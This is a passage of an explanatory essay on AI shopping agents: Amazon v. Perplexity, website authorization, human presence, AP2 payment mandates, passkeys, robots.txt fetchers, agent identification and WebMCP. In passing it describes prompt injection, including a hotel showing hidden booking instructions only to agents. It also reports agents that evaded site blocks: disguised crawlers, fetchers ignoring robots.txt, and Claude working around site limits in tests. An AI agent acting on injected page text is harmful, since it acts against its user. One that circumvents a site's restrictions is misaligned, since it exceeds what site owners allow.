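Goldman also draws a comparison with a 2007 case that resembles the reseller's. A company called RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets from Ticketmaster. Goldman understands, though the facts remain murky, that RMG also routed the brokers' requests through many of its own network addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. If only users access websites, the shop could hold the reseller responsible for running 500 sessions, but might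 not be able to hold the agent's maker responsible. Goldman expects courts to avoid this result by examining how much the maker does to help, though nobody yet knows how much help is too much. A maker that disguised the reseller's 500 sessions as 500 different households would be in a weak position.

### Whether customers can pass on their access

Outside groups argued about the question the judges left open. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). They argued that a service "stands in the user's shoes" when it opens information the user is allowed to see, at the user's request and with the user's consent. They were mainly concerned about journalists and researchers. Some studies of social media, for example, depend on volunteers who install software that records what a platform shows them.

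The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,200 US publishers, argued that users cannot "pass along" their access to a bot or other third party that the site has told to stay out. In its view, only the site's owner can authorize entry. Publishers have a commercial interest in the question because they sell subscriptions and advertising to human readers. The Alliance accepted that Perplexity would break no law if it opened only pages visible without logging in, so the disagreement is about pages that require a login.

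The Alliance also asserted that Perplexity operates the bot and runs it on its own servers. EFF more precisely said that the Assistant runs in the user's browser and only the AI systems that direct it are on Perplexity's servers, and the appeals court accepted that account. The Alliance's argument about permission does not depend on where the Assistant runs, and it would apply more strongly to Muse.

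Both sides' arguments lead to odd results if taken literally. If the user's consent were always enough, a newspaper subscriber could let an AI company copy every article behind the paywall for the company's own use. If only the site's permission counted, a shop could warn a blind customer's sighted neighbor not to log in for the customer, and the neighbor might break federal law by helping anyway. The Ninth Circuit has warned against reading that law, the CFAA, in a way that makes criminals of friends and relatives who share passwords. It would make more sense for a customer's permission to cover what the agent does for that customer, but not what the maker does with the data for its own purposes.

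Constantin reports that Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, instead likened shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A delivery app is a business with its own ordering page, and the diner deals with the restaurant only through the app. Someone using Comet, by contrast, is logged in to Amazon and buys on Amazon's own page. Muse is a little closer to the delivery app, because it supplies the browser and a new card number for each purchase, but its user may still buy through an ordinary Amazon account.

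### The warning about screen readers

EFF warned in its brief that Amazon's position would let websites forbid password managers, screen readers and other accessibility features. It noted that Facebook had threatened the developers of Friendly, an alternative browser, under anti-hacking laws in 2020. The ACLU gave a similar warning in a web post, *Significant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle*, but not in its brief. Its examples included browser extensions that change text spacing for people with visual or cognitive disabilities, and pop-up blockers that may protect people with photosensitive epilepsy.

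The ACLU reasoned that Amazon's complaint had little to do with AI. Amazon objected to software that handles pages automatically, with the user's consent, after the user has logged in, which a screen reader also does.

But in Amazon's case, Perplexity also continued after an explicit warning, received customers' account information on its own servers, and sent back instructions for what to click. Chesney relied on the first two of these facts. The table compares some aids for blind people with Comet on what information the company receives and what actions it directs.

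| Software | Sends page content to a company's servers | A company's model chooses the clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional screen reader | No | No |
| Screen reader that asks an AI model to describe a photo | Yes, the photo | No |
| OLLA, the research program that let blind people operate a computer through GPT-5 | Yes | Yes |
| Comet's Assistant | Yes | Yes |

The warning is exaggerated for conventional screen readers. Their makers receive nothing from the customer's Amazon account, so Amazon would struggle to show that they obtained information, as the CFAA requires. It would also have to prove a loss of $5,000. A shop that ordered a screen reader's maker to keep out would risk a discrimination lawsuit from its blind customers. The judges could have ruled for Amazon on narrow grounds without endangering these products.

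The warning is much stronger for newer aids. If a blind customer used a web version of OLLA on Amazon after Amazon had objected, Amazon's argument against Comet would apply almost unchanged, because no element of a CFAA claim depends on whether the software's user is disabled. Screen readers that send photos to an AI model are in between, since a photo of a sweater on a public page is far less sensitive than an order history.

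The News/Media Alliance proposed that a bot should have no authorization if it fails to identify itself on a site that requires it to. The Alliance had AI agents and scrapers in mind, and a conventional screen reader would probably not count as a bot. A program like OLLA probably would, so its users might have to reveal that they were using it, while users of conventional screen readers could shop without disclosing theirs.

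### What sites can still do

The judges limited their decision to what access means under the two anti-hacking laws, as applied to Comet's Assistant on Amazon with the evidence they had. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They were deciding only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the trial court could still reach a different result on fuller evidence. Ropes & Gray notes that the judges left open how the law would treat a more autonomous agent. The overnight shopper's agent might be a harder case, although the shopper gave it the order before going to bed.

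The ruling also does not require Amazon to serve anyone's agent, and Amazon remains free to detect and block Comet if it can. Amazon blocked Muse ten days after the full court refused to rehear the Perplexity case. Muse users who tried to shop there saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

The notice relied on a contract, and according to a footnote in the ruling, Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. Contracts can restrict much that the CFAA does not. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that copying public profiles was not unauthorized access under the CFAA. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, and hiQ accepted $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

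A shopper who buys one pair of shoes through an agent has done nothing comparable. But the shopper is the person who agreed to Amazon's terms, so the reasoning that protected Perplexity leaves its customers open to a claim for breaking them. Few shops would want to sue their customers over such a small purchase. They could more easily close the account, or sue the agent's maker for tortious interference (wrongfully getting someone to break a contract). The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists this among the claims that remain possible, along with trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, in this case the site's servers).

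Goldman sees a conflict here. If every website can ban software by contract, people could incur legal liability through ordinary browsing because they did not check each site's terms. Yet Amazon had made its wishes clear, and websites need legal support against hostile visitors.

If a site's terms ban all AI agents, the blind shopper would breach them by using one to press an unlabeled payment button. An exception for "assistive technology" might not help, because Comet would probably not qualify under the definition in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, though it could under the one in the Assistive Technology Act. A site that wanted to protect these customers would do better to base the exception on the customer's need. If the terms had no exception, the shopper could still ask for one as a reasonable modification under the ADA.

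## What it means for a human to be present

Amazon's case against Perplexity left open how the law would treat an agent that works with less supervision than Comet. One answer is to protect an agent only while a human is present, but "present" can mean that the person started the task, is watching it, can stop it, or approves its important steps. A person can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, the Muse customer who pockets the phone until it is time to tap "approve" has started the task and approved the purchase without watching the agent work.

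### Starting, watching, stopping and approving

People can be more or less involved in starting an agent's task, watching it, stopping it, and approving what the agent does. They can give the agent a task just before it begins, schedule one for the night, or set up a monthly order for coffee. They can follow every click or read a summary afterward. A stop button is useful only if they can press it before the agent does something they can't undo, and at a checkout they may have only a few seconds. Their approval might cover one pair of shoes at one price, any black pair under $100, or whatever the agent picks.

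| User | Started the task | Watching | Can stop it | Approves the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind shopper | Yes, just now | By ear, if the agent reports its steps | Yes, if the stop control works with a screen reader | Yes, if the agent asks in a form the shopper can use |
| Watching shopper | Yes, just now | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agent asks |
| Overnight shopper | Yes, hours earlier | No | Not while asleep | Only in advance |
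| Reseller | Yes, 500 times over | One window at a time | Rarely in time | Possibly, with 500 clicks |
| User who cannot supervise | Yes, perhaps with help | No | Not reliably | Only in advance |

A rule that protected every agent a person had started would cover all five users, including the reseller. A rule that required the person to watch the agent would exclude the user who cannot supervise, and would cover the watching shopper only until they stepped away. A rule that required approval at the time of purchase would cover the customer with the phone in a pocket, but also a reseller who approved 500 purchases one at a time.

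The definitions of user-directed and autonomous agents overlap for the same reason, and Muse fits both while the phone is in the customer's pocket.

Some products are designed for this middle ground. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a built-in browser for handing web tasks to the AI model Claude "while you keep working", such as collecting a month's invoices from a supplier's site. The user is at the keyboard and could look over at any moment, but is probably reading something else. A separate product, Claude in Chrome, works on the page the user already has open. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* offers businesses agents that run in the cloud on a schedule, perhaps with nobody at a keyboard.

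### Reasons to require a human

Requiring a person's attention would limit how much they can do with agents far more if they had to watch each task than if they only had to approve it. If each purchase takes five minutes, a reseller would need almost 42 hours to watch 500 of them one after another, but less than an hour and a half to approve them at ten seconds each. The site can't see whether the reseller is watching or only approving, so a cap on sessions would limit volume more reliably than a rule about attention.

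To hold someone responsible for what an agent does, a site needs to connect the session to a person, and knowing that the person was watching adds little. If an agent buys shoes while the shopper sleeps, the shopper's name, address and card are still on the account, and the shop can charge the shopper just as it could if they had been watching.

The best reason for requiring presence is that people can catch mistakes. A shopper who is watching may notice the wrong size before the agent pays. But people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving around a dial and report when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Watching an agent that gets most purchases right is similarly dull, and it becomes harder to keep paying attention as the agent improves.

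If an agent asks for approval, the user doesn't have to watch it constantly, but people can get used to clicking "yes". In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in two browsers. Users clicked through 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious sites. People take some warnings seriously, so approval might work if agents asked rarely and about things that matter. Muse's Sentinel system, which sends only some actions to the user for approval, might help if it chooses them well.

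Even an attentive user would miss some mistakes, such as the agent failing to mention an option. Attackers can also hide instructions for the agent in a web page, a technique called prompt injection, and a person looking at the page may see nothing unusual. Anthropic acknowledges that its built-in browser, like all such agents, carries this risk.

*FP-Agent* (2026) found that AI browsing agents type, scroll and move the mouse differently from people, and differently from one another. Its detector caught all seven agents tested, while Cloudflare's caught one. These results cast doubt on the claim that a session with a human present looks like ordinary browsing, which a defender of agents might use to argue that the site has no reason to treat it differently. The AI model does the clicking whether or not anyone is watching, so a shop could use such a detector to identify an agent but not to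 determine whether its user was present.

However, a shop has more reason to care about how many pages an agent opens and how many orders it cancels than about odd mouse movements, which do the shop no harm. An agent that buys one pair of shoes overnight, while its user sleeps, may cause less trouble than one that opens all 60 product pages to compare them while its user watches.

### One purchase with the shopper present

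Payment companies already distinguish between purchases made with and without a human present. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a common way for agents to show shops and payment companies what a user has authorized. Google has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards.

The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that a human is present under AP2 if they are available when the payment needs authorization. The user authorizes a purchase through digitally signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle it. Either kind can be "closed", meaning it authorizes one finished order, or "open", meaning it sets limits for an order the agent has yet to put together.

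The documentation includes a sample purchase of one pair of gold sneakers, in a women's size 9, for $199. If the watching shopper bought them, the purchase would go roughly as follows, based on AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of the items and price.
2. The agent drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the shopper the shoes and the price.
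3. The shopper approves, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and issues a token that pays for this order.
5. The shop checks the checkout mandate against the cart and starts the payment. The shop's payment processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to the same order.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the trusted surface to run on fixed code with no AI model involved. Otherwise, a model that misread the order could repeat its mistake in what it shows the shopper. The specification also notes that an ordinary checkout page can often replace this arrangement, since the user approves the final order either way.

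Under AP2, a shopper who puts the phone away during step 1 and taps "approve" later counts as present, just like one who watches every click.

### The same purchase overnight

Suppose the overnight shopper wants the same sneakers when the sale begins at three. Before the shopper goes to bed, the agent has to restate the purchase as it has interpreted it. The shopper confirms this with a fingerprint or similar check, and the trusted surface signs two open mandates. In the sample, they allow one pair of this sneaker, from one named shop, for at most $200. They also contain the agent's public key, so that other software cannot use them.

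At three o'clock, the agent fills a cart and the shop signs a record of the order at $199. The agent signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The credential provider checks the price against the limit, and the shop checks that the cart contains what the shopper allowed. If the agent ordered ten pairs or the wrong size, the shop would have to reject the order.

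The signed limits protect against these two mistakes better than a tired shopper watching a screen does. They protect less well when the instructions are vague, because the agent drafts the open mandates itself. If the shopper asks for "good running shoes", the agent lists the acceptable pairs, and the shopper may approve the list without much thought.

The sample mandates expire after an hour, so a shopper who goes to bed at eleven would need to sign one that lasts longer. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish the task. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists other limits users can set, including payment dates, a total budget and how often the agent may repeat a purchase. For example, a user could allow one coffee order a month for a year.

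The shop can also require a human by returning an error called "unresolved_constraint", after which the user has to come back and approve the final order. AP2 provides this error for cases such as a request that doesn't specify an exact product. The overnight shopper would be annoyed to wake up without the shoes, but the user who cannot supervise might never be able to complete the purchase.

Mandates are good evidence of what someone authorized, but who authorized it can be less certain. AP2 lets the agent's provider sign with its own key instead of the user's, and the sample open mandates carry a key labeled as the provider's. When the provider signs, the shop has to rely on the provider's claim that the shopper approved, much as the relay fund had to rely on AT&T's claims about its callers.

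The mandates also cover only the purchase. An agent could read years of order history before it filled the cart, and neither mandate would record that. AP2 also requires the shop to sign the order and check the mandates, so it does not help a customer whose agent clicks through the pages of a shop that does not want agents.

According to the FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, one of its working groups is still trying to establish "clear boundaries between user-initiated and agent-initiated actions". Another is developing payment specifications based on AP2 and a similar contribution from Mastercard.

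### What a passkey proves

Passkeys let people log in with a touch, a face scan or a PIN instead of a password. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) completed the third version of the standard behind them, *Web Authentication* (WebAuthn), in summer 2026. When someone logs in, the site sends a random value and the user's device signs it with a private key that the site never receives.

The signed reply carries two yes-or-no signals. "User presence" means that someone interacted with the device, usually by touching it. "User verification" means that the device also checked something such as a PIN or fingerprint. A site can require user verification or accept user presence alone.

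According to W3C (2025), a passkey's reply to a site proves the "presence and consent" of the user who registered the passkey. But a relative who knows the PIN can also pass this check. The site also relies on the device's report being accurate, and software can report a touch that never happened. A site can ask for proof of the device's type, but many passkeys don't provide it.

Even a genuine signal shows only that someone was present at that moment. A shopper who watches the agent and one who leaves it running overnight can both log in with a fingerprint, and the site will receive the same signals from each. The site then typically gives the browser a cookie, and the agent can use the account until the cookie expires. A shop could ask for another fingerprint at checkout, which would prove that someone was there at that point, but not that they had watched the agent or read the order.

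### Pages that a user asked for

AI companies rely on a much weaker kind of presence when they decide whether to obey robots.txt. Their crawlers collect pages automatically, for instance to build a search index, while their fetchers retrieve a page because a user asked for something. Google says its common crawlers always respect robots.txt. Its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore it, because a user requested the page.

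Google's list of these fetchers includes Google-Agent, the name used by agents that run on Google's computers and browse and act for users. It also includes Google Read Aloud, which reads web pages out in a synthetic voice. Google's policy therefore already treats an AI agent and a text-to-speech tool alike because both act at a user's request, which is the basis of the argument by analogy. But Read Aloud reads a page to the person who requested it, while Google-Agent may also fill in a form there.

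OpenAI takes a similar position on ChatGPT-User, which visits pages when people ask ChatGPT questions. It says robots.txt rules "may not apply" because a user initiates the visit. An earlier version of its documentation applied the rules to ChatGPT-User as well, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Perplexity says its fetcher generally ignores robots.txt for the same reason, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports.

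Anthropic disagrees. It says its fetcher, Claude-User, obeys robots.txt even when a user has asked for the page, and a site can block it without blocking the company's other bots. A separate policy covers the browsers that Anthropic hosts for agents such as Claude Duet. *Duet is a polite agent* (Loosemore, 2026) found that Duet identifies itself to sites as an agent. Stated policies are an imperfect guide to conduct. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (Corral, Singhal and colleagues) accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Claude had worked around site restrictions.

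The difference between these policies affects many sites. In the first half of 2026, ChatGPT-User opened forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt, according to TollBit figures cited by Search Engine Journal. TollBit, which tracks AI bots, counts every such visit as a bypass, whereas OpenAI would say that the rule may not have applied.

A user's request is a weak reason for an exception because it shows at most that a person started the process. One question to a chatbot may lead it to open a dozen pages that the user never sees, and the site cannot check that anyone asked a question. Google's list of user-triggered fetchers even includes Feedfetcher, which crawls news feeds for Google News, and that is hard to regard as one person's visit.

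These signals therefore give a site quite different information.

| Signal | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AP2, human present | Someone approved this order at this price | Whether they watched the agent shop |
| AP2, human not present | Someone set limits, and the order fits them | Whether anyone could have stopped it |
| Passkey, user presence | Someone touched the device | Who it was, and what happened afterward |
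| Passkey, user verification | Someone also passed the device's PIN or biometric check | What happened afterward |
| User-triggered fetch | A company says that a person asked | Whether anyone is watching or will see the page |

None of the signals shows that a person is watching. A site could demand frequent touches, which would be tiresome, or ask the agent's maker to monitor the user's screen, which would be intrusive. In practice, a law requiring a person to be present would probably end up requiring that the person approve what the agent does.

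### Users who cannot supervise

The most serious objection to requiring presence is that the more help a disabled person needed from an agent, the less protection the agent would have. The comparison with screen readers is persuasive because some people cannot use a website without help. Yet a presence requirement would protect the shopper who watches the agent but could have used the checkout alone, and exclude someone too ill to supervise it for even five minutes.

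The condition could also exclude people who can supervise an agent, but not in the expected way. A blind user cannot follow an agent that shows its progress only visually, as Comet did at one point in the Milan test. Someone who cannot use their hands might see a mistake at once but be unable to reach the stop button before the agent pays.

US law gives this objection some support. A rule that a human must be watching would tend to screen out disabled customers, and the ADA allows such a rule only where it is necessary. If a signed limit of one pair and $200 would prevent the same mistakes, a shop would have to explain why it needed the rule.

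But if the condition is dropped, these users need some other protection in its place. They are the least able to notice that an agent has bought the wrong thing, and perhaps the least able to spend an afternoon arranging a refund.

Advance instructions are the most promising replacement. On a good day, someone with a fluctuating illness could spend a few minutes approving a weekly grocery order from a list of products and a named shop. AP2 already supports most of this. The user would be present once, when it suited them, instead of whenever the agent reached a checkout. Advance instructions work less well when something unexpected happens, such as the shop running out of the usual bread. They may not work at all for a person with a severe cognitive impairment who cannot judge whether the instructions are sensible.

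Spending limits need less foresight. A budget of $60 a week caps the financial loss even if every choice the agent makes is bad. But it doesn't prevent harmful mistakes that involve little or no spending, such as buying the wrong medicine, which may cost only $10, or entering invented details on a benefits form. Limiting what the agent may do, for example by keeping it away from medicines and government forms, would protect the user better, but it would also take away help with tasks that some of these users find hardest.

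The remaining possibility is a trusted supporter, such as a relative or care worker, who receives the agent's questions and can stop it. This would restore human judgment, including for people who cannot write useful instructions. Similarly, Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires governments to give disabled people access to support in making legal decisions, with safeguards against abuse.

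The safeguards matter because a supporter who can approve purchases can also make them for their own benefit. Even an honest supporter learns what the user buys, and many disabled people want an agent so they can stop asking relatives for help. A user might accept a supporter's approval for large or unusual purchases but still want to buy underwear without a brother's approval.

Current systems also make it hard to tell when a supporter is involved. AP2 has no separate role for supporters, so if a care worker approves an order on the user's phone, the record may show that the user approved it. The shop would then believe the user was present, although the care worker had supervised the agent.

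## Whether sites may identify agents and serve them differently

A site can apply special rules to AI agents only if it can tell that a visitor is using one. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves. Screen readers ordinarily don't, and many accessibility specialists have argued for years that they never should. If agents deserve the protection that assistive technology has, their makers might claim the same anonymity.

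### The case against detecting screen readers

In early 2014, WebAIM published a survey that asked screen reader users how they would feel about websites detecting their software. Of those who answered, 78.4 percent were very or somewhat comfortable with detection, rising to 86.5 percent if it made the site more accessible. Marco Zehe, who is blind and worked for Mozilla at the time, wrote in *Why screen reader detection on the web is a bad thing* (2014) that he found these results shocking and suspected that most respondents did not know what detection would involve.

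Zehe's first objection was that detection reveals a disability. People on the street can see that someone with a white cane or a guide dog is blind, but a blind person can go unnoticed on the web. Léonie Watson made the same point that year, and PowerMapper's *Detecting screen readers in analytics Pros and cons* quotes her view that "what is really being discussed is disability detection". If a site sends disabled visitors to pages with their own addresses, they can also reveal their disability by accident when they share a link, as *On Screen Reader Detection* (Roselli, 2014) pointed out.

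Zehe also expected detection to bring back inferior separate versions of websites. In the 1990s, many sites offered blind visitors a text-only version because screen readers could not handle the main one. Owners often let these versions go out of date, since maintaining two sites costs more than building one properly. Zehe's 2014 example was Audible, an audiobook seller whose "accessible" site had fewer features and kept sending users back to the standard one. In WebAIM's surveys, the share of respondents who seldom or never used such versions when they were available rose from 29.3 percent in 2014 to 45.4 percent in 2019.

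Mobile apps can already detect screen readers, and some have used this to hide features. Karl Belanger gives two examples in the National Federation of the Blind's *Access Technology Detection as an App Permission*. When Amazon added its Alexa assistant to its shopping app, the app hid the Alexa button from users running VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, without telling them. Amazon eventually restored the button after complaints. In 2020, Facebook hid its tool for designing a cartoon portrait from VoiceOver users. Both companies may have meant to spare blind users a feature that worked badly, but they didn't let those users decide whether to try it.

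Detection has good uses too. Zoom, for example, sends chat messages and alerts about people joining a meeting straight to the screen reader. Belanger therefore proposed treating detection like access to a phone's location. An app or site would have to ask permission, and a user who got a worse experience after agreeing could withdraw it.

Users have been less hostile to screen reader detection than Zehe and Watson, though they became warier over time. In WebAIM's 2019 survey, 62.5 percent were comfortable with it, and about 73 percent said they would be if it improved access. Respondents with disabilities were more comfortable than those without. However, the higher figure depends on a benefit that sites would be free not to deliver.

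### Whether agents can claim the same anonymity

In its lawsuit, Amazon complains that Perplexity's Comet browser identifies itself as Google Chrome and so "covertly poses as a human customer". Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* replies that browsers have disguised themselves for decades. Chrome's user-agent string contains the names Mozilla and Safari, and the Vivaldi browser mostly sends Chrome's string unchanged. Browser makers do this because sites often switch off features for browsers they don't recognize. Perplexity's disguise is harder to defend than Vivaldi's because Amazon had told Perplexity directly to keep its agent out.

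The two main arguments for hiding a screen reader apply differently to an agent. Muse has users of every kind, so a shop that detects it learns nothing about whether a customer is blind. But if a blind shopper used OLLA, a research program built to work with screen readers, the program's name would reveal the disability. The case for letting an agent stay anonymous is therefore stronger the more closely it resembles conventional assistive technology.

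Worse treatment is a concern with every agent. For example, an agent that obeyed Amazon's terms could not buy anything for its user. A site that recognized agents could also show them higher prices or fewer products.

Identification could make an agent easier to attack. Educated Guesswork gives the example of a hotel that adds instructions to its page to make an agent book a suite when the user wanted the cheapest room. If the hotel puts the instructions in ordinary text, human visitors may notice and complain. But if the hotel could recognize agents, it could show the instructions only to them.

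Sites have reasons to identify agents that they don't have for screen readers. The user of a screen reader chooses every step, so a shop has no legitimate reason to know about the software. When a model chooses the steps, the shop may reasonably want to ask for confirmation before an unusual order, or to know which company to call if an agent starts ordering the wrong quantity for all its users. The case for letting general-purpose agents conceal what they are is therefore weak, but users have a much stronger claim not to get worse service for using one.

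### Signed requests

A user-agent string is poor identification in any case, because any scraper can send the name of a respectable agent. Web Bot Auth is an attempt to fix this. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google proposed it in 2025 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, and OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests this way the same year. If Meta used it for Muse, a visit to a shoe shop would go roughly like this:

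1. Meta creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. When Muse requests a page, it adds Meta's domain and a signature made with the private key. The signature covers the shop's address and an expiry time, so nobody can copy it for use at another shop or next week.
3. The shop, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
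4. The shop admits the agent, refuses it or sets limits for it.

The signature shows the shop that the request came from someone who holds Meta's key. It does not show who the user is, what the user asked for or whether anyone is watching. It also does not show that Muse will behave well, since a fraudster can publish a key as easily as Meta can.

Somebody therefore has to decide which signers to trust, and the proposal leaves this to each site. Few shops have the time to assess hundreds of agents, so many are likely to rely on a list from a company such as Cloudflare, which already lists agents that sign their requests. That company would have great influence over which agents people can use. Meta would have no trouble getting on the list, but the makers of a small tool for blind users might, unless the company took steps to include them.

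A user's privacy depends on how many people share a signing key. If Meta signs for all its users with one key, a shop learns only that a Muse user has arrived, but if each user had a separate key, shops could follow that person from site to site. A shop already knows who a logged-in shopper is, so the signature reveals only that the shopper uses an agent. That fact is sensitive for a user of a tool like OLLA, and the shop could keep it in the shopper's account for years.

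Signing also works better for Muse than for Comet. Meta can keep Muse's key secret on its own servers. But if every copy of Comet contained the same private key, somebody would soon extract it and sign a scraper's requests as Comet. Perplexity could sign each request on its servers instead, but it would then learn about every page the agent opened.

A related technique, Privacy Pass, would protect users better. The user gets digital tokens from a company that knows who they are, and a site can check that a token is genuine without being able to link it to the user. The issuer could give each customer only enough tokens for a few sessions at a time, which would restrict the reseller with 500 sessions but not the watching shopper. The shop would still have to trust the issuer to be strict, as the relay fund trusted AT&T.

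### Disclosure with a duty not to discriminate

Lawmakers could require agents to identify themselves and, in return, forbid sites from treating the agents' users worse. A shop could then demand a signature from the agent, but it would have to offer the user the same shoes at the same price as if the user had visited the site directly. It could still set rules to address a particular risk, such as requiring confirmation before a large order. Without this ban on worse treatment, requiring agents to identify themselves would mainly make them easier to block.

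US disability regulations let a business give disabled customers a separate service only if this is necessary to serve them as effectively as others, and even then the business may not exclude them from the ordinary service. Applied to agents, this rule would let a shop offer them a separate interface but not block them from its ordinary site.

Such a duty would be hard to enforce where prices change from one hour or customer to the next. A shopper who pays $10 more through an agent may never find out. A regulator could send pairs of identical requests, one signed by an agent and one typed by a person, and compare the results over many visits. This would reveal missing products and extra charges fairly quickly, though a shop might blame small differences on chance.

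Users could also be allowed to turn off their agent's identification, as in Belanger's proposal. Someone who suspected worse treatment could turn it off and see whether the prices changed. This works only if the site accepts unsigned agents, which Amazon does not, so the right to turn off identification would need its own legal protection.

### How WebMCP works

Sites can also treat agents differently by giving them something better than people get. WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft, would let a web page offer functions, called tools, directly to an agent. It is named after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting AI models to outside software, but borrows only some of its ideas.

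Without WebMCP, an agent looking for black running shoes has to work through the shop's filters click by click. With it, the search takes four steps, based on the outline in the unofficial guide *WebMCP*:

1. The page registers a tool, perhaps called "search_shoes", with a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts, such as color, size and highest price.
2. The agent asks the browser which tools the page offers.
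3. The agent calls "search_shoes" with the color black, size 9 and a limit of $100.
4. The browser runs the page's own code for that tool, using the shopper's existing log-in, and the agent gets the list of matching shoes.

Developers can create tools in two ways, according to Chrome for Developers (2026). In the declarative version, they annotate an existing HTML form, and the browser builds the tool from it. In the imperative version, they write the tool in JavaScript, and it can do anything the page's code can. Google has been testing both on live websites since Chrome 149.

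Weiss (2026), in *Why WebMCP matters*, reports that Shopify, which runs online stores for many merchants, has released WebMCP tools for them, and that OpenAI supports WebMCP in ChatGPT's desktop app. Weiss, who works on Shopify's tools, prefers WebMCP to agents that deal with a shop's servers directly, because the user can see the page and take over at any point.

Chrome for Developers likewise describes WebMCP as mainly for browsing with a human in the loop. But Dominic Farolino of Google, a WebMCP editor, acknowledged in August that the interface cannot verify whether a human is driving the agent. An agent left to shop overnight could call the same tools as one whose user is watching.

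Sites can also detect agents by their tool calls. If a site's "search_shoes" code runs without anyone touching the search box, the site can infer that software called it, whatever name the browser sent. *WebMCP*, an early draft from the W3C Web Machine Learning Community Group, lists assistive technologies among the software that may call tools. If screen readers called tools, sites might gain a way to detect them, which Zehe and Watson opposed.

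### Safari's objection and the reply

On June 11, 2026, the team behind WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari, formally opposed WebMCP. Mike Wyrzykowski wrote for the team that an agent acting for a user is "in effect, assistive technology" and that "the site should not single it out for different treatment". In *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, Grigsby (2026) quotes the statement and would like its approach to become a design principle for the web.

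The Safari team's view is that if an agent cannot work out how to use a page, the page's own code is at fault. The team thinks the developer should fix the HTML and ARIA, which people, assistive technology and agents all rely on. If the developer writes a tool for agents instead, blind customers get nothing from the work. The team also doubted that tools would be reliable, because an agent still has to choose a tool by its description. Hidde's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the team's statement that the specification gives "no guarantee" that the description matches what the tool does.

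Wyrzykowski was arguing against special favors for agents, but the principle would also count against blocking them. If a site should let an agent operate it as the user would, Amazon should not block Comet. The principle would also count against requiring agents to identify themselves, since sites do not ask this of screen readers. The statement does not cover the choices that agents make for their users.

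Replying to the W3C's reviewers on behalf of WebMCP, Farolino (2026) argued that better HTML would not be enough. Farolino cited developers' tests in which agents using WebMCP were four to five times faster than agents clicking through pages, and three to eight times cheaper to run. Farolino also pointed out that Mac apps are known for good accessibility, yet Apple's Siri controls them through App Intents, a system in which developers offer functions to the assistant much as they would through WebMCP.

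Weiss added that nobody could define HTML in advance for everything that shops want to offer. Shopify's tools already include searching a store's policies and managing orders, and other kinds of site would need quite different tools.

Developers in Google's trial seem to agree with them. In the comment as it appears in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), Farolino counted about 172 million registrations of imperative tools and about 20,000 of declarative ones. A single large platform like Shopify could account for much of the difference, because each visit to one of its stores may count as a new registration.

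Osman (2026), in *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility*, takes a position between the two sides. The accessibility tree can describe a date picker and a passenger counter, but it cannot express "book Berlin to Amsterdam in August for one adult and two infants" as one task. A tool can, and this may greatly help people who find operating each control difficult or impossible, such as a user whose illness causes exhaustion within minutes.

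Osman worries about tools that bypass the page. In the proposal's example, a tool called "addToCart" sends the order straight to the shop's server. If the shop's real add-to-cart button has no label, a blind customer using a screen reader is still stuck, while agents succeed and the shop sees no sign of trouble. Osman would therefore require tools to work through controls that people can also use, but concedes that such a rule could guarantee only that a button exists, not that it has a sensible label.

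This compromise keeps most of what each side wants. It would make some tools slower to write, and it would not suit tools that don't naturally correspond to a button. But a shop's most important actions, such as searching, adding to the basket and paying, already have controls on the page.

### The W3C's review

The W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposals for their effect on the web as a whole, took up WebMCP in June. Some members thought WebMCP's tools were a natural fit for developers, while others doubted that the web needed an extra layer that users cannot see. One member, Matthew Atkinson, saw promise for disabled people because they often don't know that a site or browser has a feature that would help them, and an agent could find it for them.

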